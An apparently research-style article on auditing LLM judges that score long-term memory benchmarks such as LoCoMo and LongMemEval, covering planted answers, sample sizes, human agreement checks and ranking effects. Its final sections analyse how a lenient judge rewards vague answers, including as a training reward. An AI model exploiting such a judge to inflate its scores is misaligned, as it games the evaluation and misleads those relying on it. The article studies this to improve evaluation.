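Replies of equal length can still differ in other ways. For another part of *TWIST*, Panda had GPT-4o write draft messages, some of which contradicted an earlier conversation. The contradictory and harmless drafts were almost equally long, at about 16 tokens. When GPT-4o saw the drafts without the conversation, it still flagged 71% of the contradictory ones, against 10% to 15% of the harmless ones, because something in their style differed. A tester can check planted answers for the same problem by giving them to the judge without the reference answer. If the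 judge can still tell many of the wrong ones from the right ones, some of its rejections in the real test may be unrelated to the missing fact.

**Correct paraphrases** show how often a judge rejects correct answers. A judge that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero on planted wrong answers, so that rate means little without the false rejection rate. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) describes a LongMemEval test in which every scoring run includes some planted correct and wrong answers, and the judge has to get at least 90% of them right. This is a good practice that can catch a judge that has stopped working properly. But the correct answers appear to be copies of the reference answers, which are too easy to show whether the judge would accept a paraphrase such as "a necklace made of shells".

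People should confirm the labels before the judge sees the answers, because models asked to plant a specific error often fail to do so. Of about 490 items generated for Panda's draft messages, 200 passed automatic checks. Two people then labelled those 200 without seeing the intended labels. After discussing their disagreements, they dropped 39 items, including 36 of the 74 drafts that were supposed to contain a contradiction. Often the quoted evidence didn't establish the fact that the draft was supposed to contradict.

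Annotators also need enough information to catch mistakes in the answer key. In *SubtleMemory* (2026), people labelled 225 answers to 45 questions, and the judge agreed with them almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa 0.963). These annotators had the same information as the judge, including lists of correct and incorrect answers. This fairly tests whether the judge applies its instructions as a person would, but people who rely on the same answer key are likely to repeat its mistakes. They would have to read the conversation to catch a wrong reference answer like the Ferrari one.

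If the annotators disagree about a borderline reply such as "a necklace", the tester can drop it from the main test or report it separately, but shouldn't count either mark as an error.

The tester then has the judge mark each reply in a separate request, so one reply can't influence another's mark. The tester should report the acceptance rate for each class, the false rejection rate for the paraphrases, and the number of verdicts the program couldn't read. A rate pooled across classes would mostly reflect how many replies of each class the tester wrote.

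### How many planted answers a test needs

For a test with n planted answers of one class, of which the judge accepts a share p, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

In the LoCoMo audit, the judge accepted 62.8% of the 1,540 vague wrong answers, with a 95% margin of error of 2.4 percentage points (60.4% to 65.2%). It accepted around 11% of the specific wrong answers, with a margin of about 1.6 points. Chance can't explain the difference between the two rates.

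If the judge marked each answer three times, the sample size is still 1,540, because repeated marks of the same answer mostly agree. When Chanhnourack had GPT-4o mark the same 500 answers again, only three marks changed.

The formula breaks down when the judge makes no mistakes. With p = 0 it gives a margin of zero, as if a dozen correct rejections could prove a judge perfect. A better approach is to ask how likely a spotless result would be if the judge were not good enough. A judge that accepts 5% of a class rejects one answer with probability 0.95 and n answers in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ:

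0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051
0.95⁵⁹ = 0.049

A tester needs 59 planted wrong answers, all rejected by the judge, to rule out an acceptance rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. If the judge accepts one, the tester needs 93 in total, and if it accepts two, 124.

| Planted answers in the class | Margin if the judge accepts 63% | Rates ruled out if it accepts none |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±27 points | above 22% |
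| 59 | ±12 points | above 5% |
| 96 | ±10 points | above 3% |
| 300 | ±5.5 points | above 1% |
| 1,540 | ±2.4 points | above 0.2% |

Most of Chanhnourack's full runs had 12 planted wrong answers, and the judge rejected them all. That rules out only acceptance rates above 22%. A small test can still catch a very lenient judge. The 90% threshold requires the judge to reject at least 11 of the 12 answers. If all 12 were vague and the judge accepted 63% of such answers, its chance of passing would be about 1 in 7,000.

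The row for 96 answers corresponds to the smallest category of LoCoMo questions. Small categories leave wide margins of error around every score, so Penfield wants 400 questions in every category of a new benchmark.

Fifty-nine answers are the minimum, and many good judges will fail a test that small. A judge that really accepts only 2% of a class has a 30% chance of getting through 59 answers without a mistake. With 300 answers, the tester can allow up to eight acceptances and still rule out a rate of 5%, and the same judge passes about 85% of the time. For a benchmark that many people will use, 300 answers per class seems a reasonable target.

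A judge can meet a threshold on its observed rate, like the one in *TWIST*, even if its true rate does not. The plan has 270 questions about changing facts in the LoCoMo conversations, so each class would have at most 270 decoys. A judge could accept 13 of them and still reject 95.2%, but the 95% interval for its true acceptance rate would run from about 3% to 8%. To rule out a true acceptance rate of 5%, it could accept no more than seven.

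All of these calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent, but errors usually aren't. A judge that misreads one reference answer may accept several wrong replies to that question. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, where errors clustered by question, the 95% interval around the error rate of 4.72% runs from 2.6% to 6.9%. The simple formula would give 3.7% to 5.7%, less than half as wide. A tester can allow for clustering by resampling whole questions, or whole conversations, when calculating the interval.

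LoCoMo's 1,540 questions come from only ten conversations, so the audit's margin of error is probably wider than 2.4 points. If it were wider by the same factor as in the science test, the range for vague answers would be roughly 57% to 68%, still far above the rate for specific errors. For a judge close to the 5% limit, the same adjustment could change whether it passes.

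## Human checks of judges on real answers

Planted answers show which errors a judge will accept, but not how often it errs on the answers that memory systems write. Measuring that requires people to mark a sample of real answers and compare their marks with the judge's. Several papers on memory systems include such a check, and their results differ on whether judges are too lenient or too strict.

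### Opposite errors on the same benchmark

The largest check is in *LazyMem*, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Three expert annotators reviewed every mark the judge gave to 12 methods on 314 LoCoMo questions and to 13 methods on 100 LongMemEval questions, and settled each case by majority vote. They saw the question, the reference answer, the reply and the judge's mark, and could consult the conversation.

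On LoCoMo, human checkers reversed 294 of the judge's 3,768 marks. In 293 of these cases, the judge had rejected a correct answer. On LongMemEval, they reversed 34 of 1,300 marks because the judge had rejected 18 correct answers and accepted 16 wrong ones.

The judge made about as many false rejections as false acceptances on the LongMemEval answers, but its false acceptance rate was higher because fewer of the answers were wrong. It rejected 18 of the 983 correct answers, or 1.8%, and accepted 16 of the 317 wrong ones, or 5.0%.

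Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026), in *REMem*, found a different pattern on LoCoMo. They checked 100 randomly chosen answers that a judge had marked using the Mem0 prompt, which includes an instruction to be generous towards answers on the same topic. The judge's marks matched the human marks on 93 answers. Of the other seven, the judge had accepted five that were wrong and rejected two that were correct.

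They also report that people accepted 71 of the answers and the judge 74, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People say correct | 69 | 2 |
| People say wrong | 5 | 24 |

These counts give a correlation of 0.827 between the two sets of marks, the same figure Shu and colleagues report. The judge accepted 5 of the 29 wrong answers, or 17%.

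The next table compares the error rates. The LoCoMo counts for *LazyMem* are approximate because they come from rounded scores.

| Check | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LazyMem*, LoCoMo | 293 of about 2,480 (11.8%) | 1 of about 1,280 (0.1%) | 92.2% |
| *LazyMem*, LongMemEval | 18 of 983 (1.8%) | 16 of 317 (5.0%) | 97.4% |
| Shu and colleagues, LoCoMo | 2 of 71 (2.8%) | 5 of 29 (17.2%) | 93.0% |

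The two LoCoMo checks have almost the same overall agreement but opposite errors, and chance can't explain the difference. With only 29 wrong answers, the 95% interval around the 17% is wide, from about 6% to 36%, but even 6% is far above one in 1,280.

The prompts may explain part of it. *LazyMem* says it used the official judge prompts released with each benchmark's original paper. But LoCoMo's original paper scored answers with token F1, which needs no judge prompt, so it is unclear which LoCoMo prompt this means. The judge's mistakes suggest that it wasn't the Mem0 prompt, which tells judges to accept relative dates. The judge often failed to match a relative date such as "last week" to the date in the reference answer. The judge also rejected answers over small differences in wording, such as "3" against "3 weddings".

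The judges also seem to have treated incomplete lists differently. Shu and colleagues attribute their five false acceptances to incomplete lists and mistakes in reasoning about time. In one failure that *LazyMem* describes, the answer to a LoCoMo question had to include both a mansion and a Ferrari, and the system's answer, which named only the Ferrari, was counted as wrong.

The annotators for *LazyMem* saw the judge's mark before deciding, so they may have agreed with it too readily. This could hide both false acceptances and false rejections. But it doesn't easily explain why nearly all the errors they found on LoCoMo were false rejections, since they found 16 false acceptances in a much smaller set of LongMemEval answers using the same procedure.

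The 3,768 marks are also weaker evidence than 3,768 independent marks would be, because they come from 12 methods answering the same 314 questions about only two conversations. One awkwardly worded reference answer could cause up to 12 false rejections.

### Disputes over partial credit

Shi, Tang and Tung (2026), in *A-TMA*, gave their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, a third label for partly correct answers. A person then checked 100 of its labels by hand, half on LoCoMo and half on the paper's own benchmark of facts that change. The checker saw the retrieved evidence but not the judge's label or the name of the memory system.

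The human and the judge chose the same label for 88% of the answers about changing facts, but for only 72% of the LoCoMo answers. Agreement across both benchmarks was 80%, and it rose to 93% when Shi and colleagues combined "correct" and "partially correct" into an "acceptable" category. So 13 of the 20 disagreements were about whether an answer was fully or only partly correct. The disputed answers often used relative dates, or named the main thing but left out a required qualifier. An example of the latter would be "a necklace" instead of "a shell necklace".

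Combining the labels this way makes sense for a rough measure of correctness. But a recall test may need to reject answers that leave out a required detail, and the 93% doesn't measure how well the judge would identify such answers.

The published figures imply that agreement would be between 80% and 87% if "partially correct" counted as wrong. All 13 of those disagreements would remain. The other seven were about whether an answer was acceptable at all, and each would remain only if one side had said "correct" rather than "partially correct".

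This range applies to the sample, which Shi and colleagues chose to cover all three of the judge's labels. Partly correct answers may be less common in an ordinary set of results. Overall agreement would then be higher, but the judge would be no better at marking partly correct answers.

### What extra words do to a judge

Long answers were among the few disputed cases in *EvalMem* (2026), a framework for finding out whether a memory system failed to store a fact, retrieve it or use it. Its judge, GPT-5 mini, marked answers from seven systems on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and a third benchmark. Two annotators independently marked a random sample of 120 answers, and a third settled their disagreements. None of them knew which system or benchmark an answer came from, or how the judge had marked it.

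The judge agreed with the final human mark on 116 of the 120, or 96.7%. The four disagreements were of three kinds:

- long answers that contained the correct value along with irrelevant, outdated details
- replies to unanswerable questions that hedged and then made a specific guess
- correct times in different wording from the reference answer

The long answers resemble the earlier example, a reply that puts Rachel in both Chicago and the suburbs. *EvalMem* doesn't say whether it was the judge or the people who accepted them.

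*LazyMem* gives examples of extra words misleading a judge in both directions. Sometimes the judge accepted a wrong answer because it contained the right name, despite a wrong date or duration. At other times it rejected a correct answer because the system had added an unnecessary caution, such as "no exact date is given". Extra length is therefore not always an advantage when a judge marks against a reference answer.

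A comparison of two judges suggests that the effect on overall scores is small. When *EvalMem* had GPT-4o mark the LoCoMo answers again, no system changed rank. MemoryOS's score changed the most, by 0.6 points, which *EvalMem* links to that system's longer answers. This is a net change of about 12 marks on 1,986 questions, though more marks may have changed and cancelled out. Both judges come from OpenAI, so they could share a weakness that this comparison wouldn't reveal.

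These checks show that length can lead a judge with a reference answer to make errors, but they don't measure a length bias because none of them reports error rates separately for short and long answers.

### How high agreement can hide a lenient judge

The 96.7% agreement in *EvalMem* leaves the judge's false acceptance rate uncertain, because most answers are usually correct. Cohen's kappa for the same sample was 0.91. Given both figures, the agreement expected by chance between the judge and people was about 63%, which is consistent with about 30 of the 120 answers being wrong.

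At least one of the four disagreements was about a correct time worded differently, which was presumably a false rejection. The other three could all have been false acceptances. The false acceptance rate in the sample could therefore range from zero to about 10% without changing the overall agreement.

The problem is worse when the judge is lenient towards only one uncommon kind of wrong answer. Suppose people mark 1,000 answers and find 700 correct and 300 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 100 are abstentions, 160 contain a specific error and 40 are vague. The judge accepts 98% of the correct answers and none of the abstentions. It accepts the other wrong answers at the same rates as GPT-4o-mini in the LoCoMo audit, which were about 11% for specific errors (18 answers here) and 63% for vague answers (25 here).

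| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People say correct | 686 | 14 |
| People say wrong | 43 | 257 |

The judge agrees with people on 943 of the 1,000 answers, or 94.3%. Its false acceptance rate over all wrong answers is 14.3%. A paper could truthfully report either figure without revealing that the judge accepts most of the vague answers.

Overall agreement depends little on how the judge treats vague answers. It would rise to 96.8% if the judge rejected all 40 vague answers and fall to 92.8% if it accepted them all. A check of 100 answers has a margin of error of nearly five points, so it couldn't reliably distinguish between these two cases.

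Kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it depends only on the four totals in the table, which don't separate vague answers from other wrong ones.

A larger random sample would help, but if 4% of answers are vague, people would have to mark about 1,475 answers to find 59 vague ones, the smallest number that can rule out a 5% acceptance rate. People would have less work if they first sorted a system's answers by kind, then checked the judge's marks on as many vague ones as they could find. None of the four memory papers reports its judge's acceptance rate for vague answers separately.

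### Why planted answers give a higher rate

The judge in the LoCoMo audit accepted 63% of planted vague answers, while the judge in *LazyMem* accepted a single wrong answer in about 1,280. These figures come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. The audit used GPT-4o-mini with the prompts from published evaluations, while *LazyMem* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and apparently a stricter prompt.

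The mix of wrong answers was probably different too, because a real system may rarely write vague answers. *LazyMem* told the answering model to be concise and to say what was missing if the memory was insufficient. A model that follows this instruction will abstain when the memory covers the topic but lacks the fact.

*EvalMem* describes a case in which a system did abstain. A LoCoMo question asks what Melanie's hand-painted bowl is a reminder of, and the reference answer is "art and self-expression". The memory system MemBox had stored the relevant sentence but retrieved other conversations about art. It replied, "The meaning is not specified," rather than giving a vague answer about creativity.

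Shu and colleagues also sorted 100 of their system's LoCoMo errors. In 46, the system gave a wrong value or misread what the question referred to. Another 19 were mistakes about times or numbers, and in 18 the system abstained even though it had retrieved the evidence. The other 17 were errors of all other kinds, including vague answers. If they took these errors from answers the judge had rejected, the count would leave out any vague answers the judge accepted.

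Models also differ in how they respond when they lack a necessary fact. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about South Korean fire-safety law. Each question needed two documents but the models received only one, so the correct choice was that the question could not be answered. GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time and HyperClovaX-14B 43%. Further training on legal texts made two other models choose it less often. The test can't show how common vague replies are, because multiple choice doesn't allow them. But the results suggest that the mix of abstentions and other wrong answers in one memory system may not hold for another.

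However, a shortage of vague answers can't fully explain the result in *LazyMem*. If its judge had accepted 63% of vague answers, and just six of the 1,280 wrong answers had been vague, there would have been only about a 3% chance of no more than one false acceptance among those six. Also, if just 100 of the wrong answers contained a specific error, an acceptance rate of 11% for such answers would predict 11 false acceptances. Either this judge was much stricter than the one in the audit, or the annotators missed some of its false acceptances.

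The annotators may also have been lenient. If they accept a vague answer that the judge wrongly accepted, the answer counts as correct and the judge's error is not counted. Gadzhiev and Kislov's verdict on the car accident shows how easily people can accept an answer that lacks the fact in the reference.

Lenient annotators can also make a judge look too strict. *LazyMem* treats "45 minutes" and "45 minutes each way" as equivalent, so it counts the judge's rejection as a mistake. If the reply was the shorter version, it left unclear whether the 45 minutes covered one journey or both, so a judge that requires every detail could reasonably reject it. Some of the 293 false rejections may be disagreements like this, although differences in wording and date format probably account for many more.

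Shu and colleagues used the Mem0 prompt and found a fairly high false acceptance rate, so their results are easier to reconcile with the audit. None of the five wrong answers their judge accepted was vague in the sense used here, since an incomplete list still states some of the required facts. But with only 29 wrong answers in total, this is weak evidence about how the judge treats vague ones. If two of the 29 had been vague, a judge that accepts 63% of such answers would still have rejected both about 14% of the time.

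The most direct way to separate these explanations would be to grade the answers from *LazyMem* with the judge and prompt from the LoCoMo audit. People have already marked those answers, so the only new human work would be to pick out the vague ones, ideally without seeing any judge's mark.

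## What judge errors do to memory-system scores and rankings

How much a judge distorts a system's score depends on the judge's error rates and on the kinds of wrong answers the system gives.

### The score as a sum

Suppose people sort a system's answers into correct answers, vague answers, specific wrong answers and abstentions. The score from the judge is then

S = a_C · C + a_V · V + a_W · W + a_U · U

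C, V, W and U are the percentages of answers that are correct, vague, specific but wrong, and abstaining, and a_C, a_V, a_W and a_U are the shares of each kind that the judge accepts. For a perfect judge, a_C is 1 and the other three rates are 0, so the score equals C.

The LoCoMo audit, which used planted wrong answers, gives an a_V of 0.6281 and an a_W of about 0.11. The table applies these rates to two new invented systems, assuming that the judge also accepts every correct answer and rejects every abstention.

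| System | Correct | Vague | Specific and wrong | Abstentions | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 70 + 1.1 = 71.1 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 + 18.8 + 1.1 = 79.9 |

System A recalls ten more facts than System B but scores 8.8 points lower. Both give the same number of specific wrong answers. B scores higher because it writes something on the right topic when it lacks a fact, while A usually abstains.

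The example assumes that B's vague answers resemble the planted ones, and a real system's might be easier or harder for the judge to reject. B needs 10 extra points from its 30 vague answers, so it still ends up with the higher score if the judge accepts more than a third of them.

A strict judge distorts the ranking less. The judge in *LazyMem* rejected about 11.8% of correct LoCoMo answers and accepted about 0.1% of wrong ones. At those rates, A would score 61.8 and B 53.0. Both scores are too low, but A still leads by nearly the right margin. This holds only if the judge rejects a similar share of each system's correct answers, which it might not do if one system words its answers unusually.

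### Why one correction for every system fails

There is a standard way to correct a score for a judge's errors. If the judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, the true percentage correct is

C = (S − f) / (t − f)

with all the quantities as percentages or all as fractions (multiply by 100 at the end if using percentages). Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

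In the example t is 100%. For f, a tester might pool the wrong answers from both systems. The judge accepts 21.04 of these 70 answers on average, which is 30.06%. The corrected scores are

A: 100 × (71.1 − 30.06) / (100 − 30.06) = 58.7
B: 100 × (79.9 − 30.06) / (100 − 30.06) = 71.3

B is still ahead, and its lead has grown from 8.8 points to 12.6. Any rates applied to both systems would keep B ahead, as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The formula subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same positive number, which can widen the gap but can't shrink or reverse it.

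The correction works if it uses a separate false acceptance rate for each system. The judge accepts 1.1 of A's 30 wrong answers (3.7%) and 19.9 of B's 40 (49.9%). With these rates, the formula gives the true scores of 70 for A and 60 for B.

A test with planted answers can't supply these rates by itself, because it doesn't show how many vague answers each system gives. People have to look at the systems' real answers. They could sort a sample from each system by kind and apply the judge's rate for each kind.

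It may be easier to check a random sample of the answers that the judge accepted. About 98.5% of A's accepted answers are correct, but only 75.1% of B's. Multiplying each measured score by that share gives 70 and 60 again. On a benchmark the size of LoCoMo, checking 100 accepted answers from each system would give a 95% margin of about 2 points for A and 7 for B, so A would nearly always rank ahead. If the judge also rejects correct answers, people need to check a sample of the rejected ones too.

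### Rankings under three judge prompts

The two-system example shows that a judge can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens. The most direct evidence comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, who ran six memory systems on LoCoMo and had GPT-4o-mini mark them under three judge prompts. They took the prompts from earlier work on three of the systems:

- **MAGMA's prompt** gives a mark from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with partial credit for incomplete answers.
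- **Nemori's prompt** allows only "correct" or "wrong". It tells the judge to be generous and accept an answer that conveys "the same meaning or topic" as the reference.
- **SimpleMem's prompt** is pass or fail and requires the core fact, but it accepts "Late October" for 25 October and dates that are off by a day or two.

| System | Token F1 | MAGMA's prompt | Nemori's prompt | SimpleMem's prompt |
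|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | 0.467 | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.665 |
| Nemori | 0.502 | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.649 |
| MemoryOS | 0.413 | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| A-Mem | 0.116 | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.482 |
| SimpleMem | 0.268 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| MemSkill | 0.082 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.127 |

Nemori's score ranges from 0.602 to 0.781 depending on the prompt. MAGMA leads it by 6.8 points under MAGMA's prompt and trails it by 4.0 under Nemori's. But a system doesn't always do best under its own prompt. SimpleMem got its lowest score under the prompt from its own paper.

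Jiang and colleagues conclude that the ranking is robust, though they acknowledge that some systems do better under prompts that suit them. Only one of the 15 pairs of systems changes order, which supports their conclusion. But the lower four systems are at least seven points apart under every prompt, so only a very large judge error would reorder them. Token F1, which counts shared words, also disagrees with Nemori's prompt about only one pair (A-Mem and SimpleMem). By this measure, it agrees with Nemori's prompt as well as MAGMA's prompt does, although Jiang and colleagues consider it less reliable than a judge.

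The two systems that changed order are the top two, where developers are most likely to advertise a lead. Three of the paper's authors also helped develop MAGMA, which comes first under two of the three prompts. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the comparison, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The result supports a narrower conclusion, that the three prompts produce the same order for systems that differ widely but don't all put the same system first.

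Judging with Nemori's prompt instead of MAGMA's raised Nemori's score by 17.9 points and MAGMA's by 7.1. It made almost no difference to SimpleMem and MemSkill, although they had the most wrong answers that a generous judge could have accepted. The systems must therefore have differed in the kinds of imperfect answer they gave. MAGMA's prompt gives 0.4 to an answer that "touches on topic but misses significant info" and 0.6 to one that is partly correct, while Nemori's prompt could give either a full mark. A rise from 0.4 to 1 on about 30% of Nemori's answers, or from 0.6 to 1 on about 45%, would explain its whole gain. Someone would have to read those answers to tell whether they were vague, incomplete, or correct but scored too low under MAGMA's prompt.

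Partial credit doesn't necessarily prevent a wrong ranking either. Suppose a judge using MAGMA's prompt gave 0.4 to each of B's vague answers and nothing to specific errors or abstentions. B would score 60 + 12 = 72 and A would score 70, so B would still rank above A.

### Rankings under different judge models

Wang and colleagues tested different judge models with the same prompt. The prompt asks whether the response is correct or equivalent to the reference answer, and does not tell the judge to be generous. The table shows the percentage of each system's answers that each judge accepted on the standard version of LongMemEval.

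| Judge | MemLoc | MemGAS | MemSkill | Memory-R1 | MemoryAgent | Mem0 | MemoryTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.40 | 60.20 | 59.14 | 45.60 | 42.80 | 42.00 | 41.40 |
| GPT-5 | 69.60 | 60.80 | 55.80 | 41.20 | 41.80 | 39.80 | 42.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.00 | 60.00 | 56.40 | 41.80 | 43.40 | 40.40 | 43.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.80 | 58.20 | 54.60 | 41.20 | 39.80 | 38.40 | 40.40 |

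The top three systems keep their order under every judge, and MemLoc, which Wang and colleagues developed, always leads by 8 to 10 points. The lower four have similar scores, and their order depends on the judge. MemoryTree comes last under GPT-4o and fourth under GPT-5. Memory-R1 leads it by 4.2 points under GPT-4o but trails it by 1.4 under GPT-5, a swing equivalent to 28 of the 500 questions. GPT-5 lowered Memory-R1's score and raised MemoryTree's, so it wasn't uniformly stricter or more lenient than GPT-4o.

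The table gives MemSkill 59.14% under GPT-4o, which isn't a possible share of 500 answers. The score may come from a different run, so the judge may not be the only reason MemSkill's lead over the lower systems changed.

Two people also marked all 500 responses and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.92). Wang and colleagues report that the human marks confirm MemLoc's lead, but they don't give a human score for each system. Those scores would show which judge, if any, ranked the lower four systems correctly.

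A smaller comparison on LoCoMo had similar results. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (Liu, 2026) tested a method that replaces old parts of a conversation with a few keywords, such as "allergy, peanut, budget", and lets the model retrieve the full text when needed. Four judges scored answers to 100 questions on a five-point scale.

| Method | DeepSeek-v3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | GLM-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
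|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmarks | 2.23 | 2.11 | 1.84 | 1.87 |
| Conversation cut to 60 turns | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 1.98 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 1.39 |

The bookmark method wins under all four judges, but its lead over the cut conversation ranges from 0.12 to 0.37. When the judges' marks are averaged, that lead is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The other two methods tie under GLM-5. All the scores are low, so how judges score poor answers matters. A method could gain on a five-point scale by recalling more facts or by writing wrong answers that seem closer to the reference.

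Both comparisons are good evidence that the winning system's lead didn't come from one judge model's bias. They are much weaker evidence against leniency that all the judges share. If four judges each accept every correct answer, more than a third of B's vague wrong answers and no other wrong answers, all four will wrongly rank B above A.

### Scores from different papers

So far, each comparison has used the same judge for every system. But readers often compare scores across papers, where both the judge and the answers may differ.

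Mem0, for example, scored 36.39% on LoCoMo in Wang and colleagues' paper and 57.79% in *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Both papers used GPT-4o mini to write the answers, but their judges differed, and only the second paper's judge prompt contained the sentence about accepting answers on the same topic. That generous prompt can't be the only reason for the difference, because token F1, which involves no judge, also rose from 8.16 in the first paper to 42.52 in the second. The answers were probably worded very differently, and the two papers may not have used the same LoCoMo questions. Wang and colleagues list 1,986 questions in the dataset, while Sheng and colleagues used the usual 1,540.

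Papers can disagree even on which of two systems scores higher. On LoCoMo, Wang and colleagues put MemSkill ahead of A-Mem, 47.21% to 40.81%, while Jiang and colleagues put A-Mem ahead by at least 25 points under all three of their judge prompts. Both comparisons used GPT-4o mini as the main model. Changing the judge prompt didn't come close to reversing the order in Jiang and colleagues' paper, so the disagreement more likely comes from how the researchers set up and ran the systems.

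Mem0, which makes a memory system, warns that the published scores it lists come from different models, judges and retrieval settings, and calls them a starting point, "not a settled ranking". Penfield Labs makes the same complaint about LoCoMo, where each system uses its own prompt for writing answers, and adds that several independent researchers couldn't reproduce published results.

The step that writes the answer can matter more than the choice of memory system. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the three best sessions that each of two memory systems found, and ran it with and without its reasoning mode. The table shows the LongMemEval scores.

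| Memory system | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MemGAS | 43.20% | 67.20% |
| MemLoc | 58.40% | 73.00% |
| MemLoc's lead | 15.2 points | 5.8 points |

Reasoning raised MemGAS's judge score by 24 points without changing what the system stored or retrieved, and it cut MemLoc's lead by more than half. But MemGAS's token F1 fell from 18.75 to 12.86, so its answers overlapped less with the wording of the references. Most of the gain may be genuine, because a model that reasons can combine facts more reliably, but the two scores don't show whether some of it came from the judge accepting answers too readily.

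Instructions to the answering model also affect which kinds of wrong answer reach the judge. Sheng and colleagues print a LoCoMo answer prompt, in the style of Mem0's, that asks for a specific answer in fewer than five or six words, without vague references to time. It neither discourages the model from replying that it found no information nor tells it what to do if the memories lack the answer. *LazyMem*, by contrast, told its model to point out what was missing.

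These instructions could lead to different answers after the same failed search. A model with *LazyMem*'s instruction will probably abstain more often, as system A does. A model told to give a short, specific answer may guess, and one with neither instruction may reply vaguely. With a lenient judge, differences in their scores would partly reflect their answer prompts.

Penfield proposes two separate rankings for this reason. In one, every system would use the same answering model and prompt, so only the retrieved memories would differ. In the other, developers could use any setup they disclosed. Separate rankings would make comparisons fairer, but a shared answer prompt would not make a lenient judge accurate, and systems that retrieve different memories could still differ in how often they give vague answers.

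Small samples add to the uncertainty. Penfield also reports that 56% of comparisons between systems within a single LoCoMo category are indistinguishable from chance. Resolving those comparisons would require more questions, even with a perfect judge.

### What a lenient judge rewards

On the usual LoCoMo questions, a system that lacks a fact gets nothing for abstaining. With the audit's acceptance rates, a vague answer earns an average of 0.63 points. A specific guess that has a probability p of being right earns

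p + 0.11 · (1 − p)

A specific answer earns more on average than the 0.63 points for a vague one only if its chance of being correct is above about 58%. If a system has found two possible souvenirs from Hawaii, each equally likely to be correct, naming one earns 0.555 points on average, while replying "a souvenir" earns 0.63. With this judge, the system therefore scores higher by leaving out the detail the question asks for, even when it has a fairly good guess.

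A perfect judge would stop rewarding vagueness but would still reward guessing, because a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention, which scores zero. A rule like Penfield's, which would give 0.10 for an honest "I don't know", would still leave abstaining well below the 0.63 for a vague answer unless the judge also became stricter.

Developers can exploit this without meaning to. If they try several answer prompts and keep the highest-scoring one, they may choose one that produces more vague answers. Score gains from better retrieval can also be misleading. Penfield Labs argue that weak retrieval produces the kind of vague answer that this judge accepts. A system's score could therefore rise as it gets better at finding the topic, even if it recalls no more facts.

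There is little evidence about how often this happens. It requires a system that gives many vague answers, which some answer prompts discourage.

Systems can also give vague answers when nothing rewards vagueness, because a model may not detect that a fact is missing. Liu tested this in four conversations by replacing an important detail, such as a peanut allergy, with a short summary that left it out. If the model had detected the gap, its certainty about its wording should have fallen. Instead, its certainty rose in two conversations and hardly changed on average. Liu attributes this to the model writing a simpler and more generic reply. This is a pilot with only four conversations, but it suggests that telling a model to abstain when it lacks a fact may not be enough.

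### Judge verdicts as a training reward

The incentive could become stronger if developers train a system on the judge's verdicts. Sheng and colleagues do this for part of their system, TIDER. A small model called a locator reads the question and a summary of the user's timeline, then predicts the dates of the relevant events. TIDER retrieves memories from those dates as well as memories with a similar meaning, and a separate model writes the answer.

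During training, the locator makes eight predictions for each question, and the training reinforces those with higher rewards than the rest of the group. The reward is

R = 0.10 · r_det + 0.25 · r_win + 0.20 · r_evd + 0.45 · r_out

The first term, r_det, is 1 if the locator correctly decides whether the question depends on time and −1 if it decides wrongly. The second, r_win, measures how well the predicted dates overlap with the right ones, and r_evd is the share of the necessary evidence that TIDER retrieves. The last and largest term, r_out, is 1 if the final answer is correct. For open-ended questions, a judge decides this by a majority of three verdicts, using the prompt that has it accept an answer if it "touches on the same topic" as the reference.

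The table works out the reward for three possible results, assuming that the locator is right that the question depends on time.

| Result | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right dates, all the evidence, correct answer accepted | 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Right dates, all the evidence, answer rejected | 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0 | 0.55 |
| Wrong dates, no evidence, vague answer accepted | 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.45 | 0.55 |

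If the judge accepts a vague answer, a run that finds nothing useful earns the same reward as one that finds everything and then fails to use it. The best result still earns much more, and the date and evidence terms reward the locator for looking in the right place. Sheng and colleagues included these terms partly because a correct answer can come from the wrong dates.

The judge that checks the evidence is also much stricter than the one that checks the answer. Its prompt doesn't allow "dim sum" in place of a particular kind of dumpling, or "Li Ming ate something" in place of what he ate. A similar rule for answers would reject "a souvenir" when the correct answer is a shell necklace.

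Taking the majority of three verdicts can make a judge more lenient. If the judge is more likely than not to accept a particular vague answer, a majority vote makes acceptance even more likely. Sheng and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score LifeBench, whose questions they also used for training. The rate at which GPT-5-mini accepts vague answers is unknown; the audit's 63% is for GPT-4o-mini.

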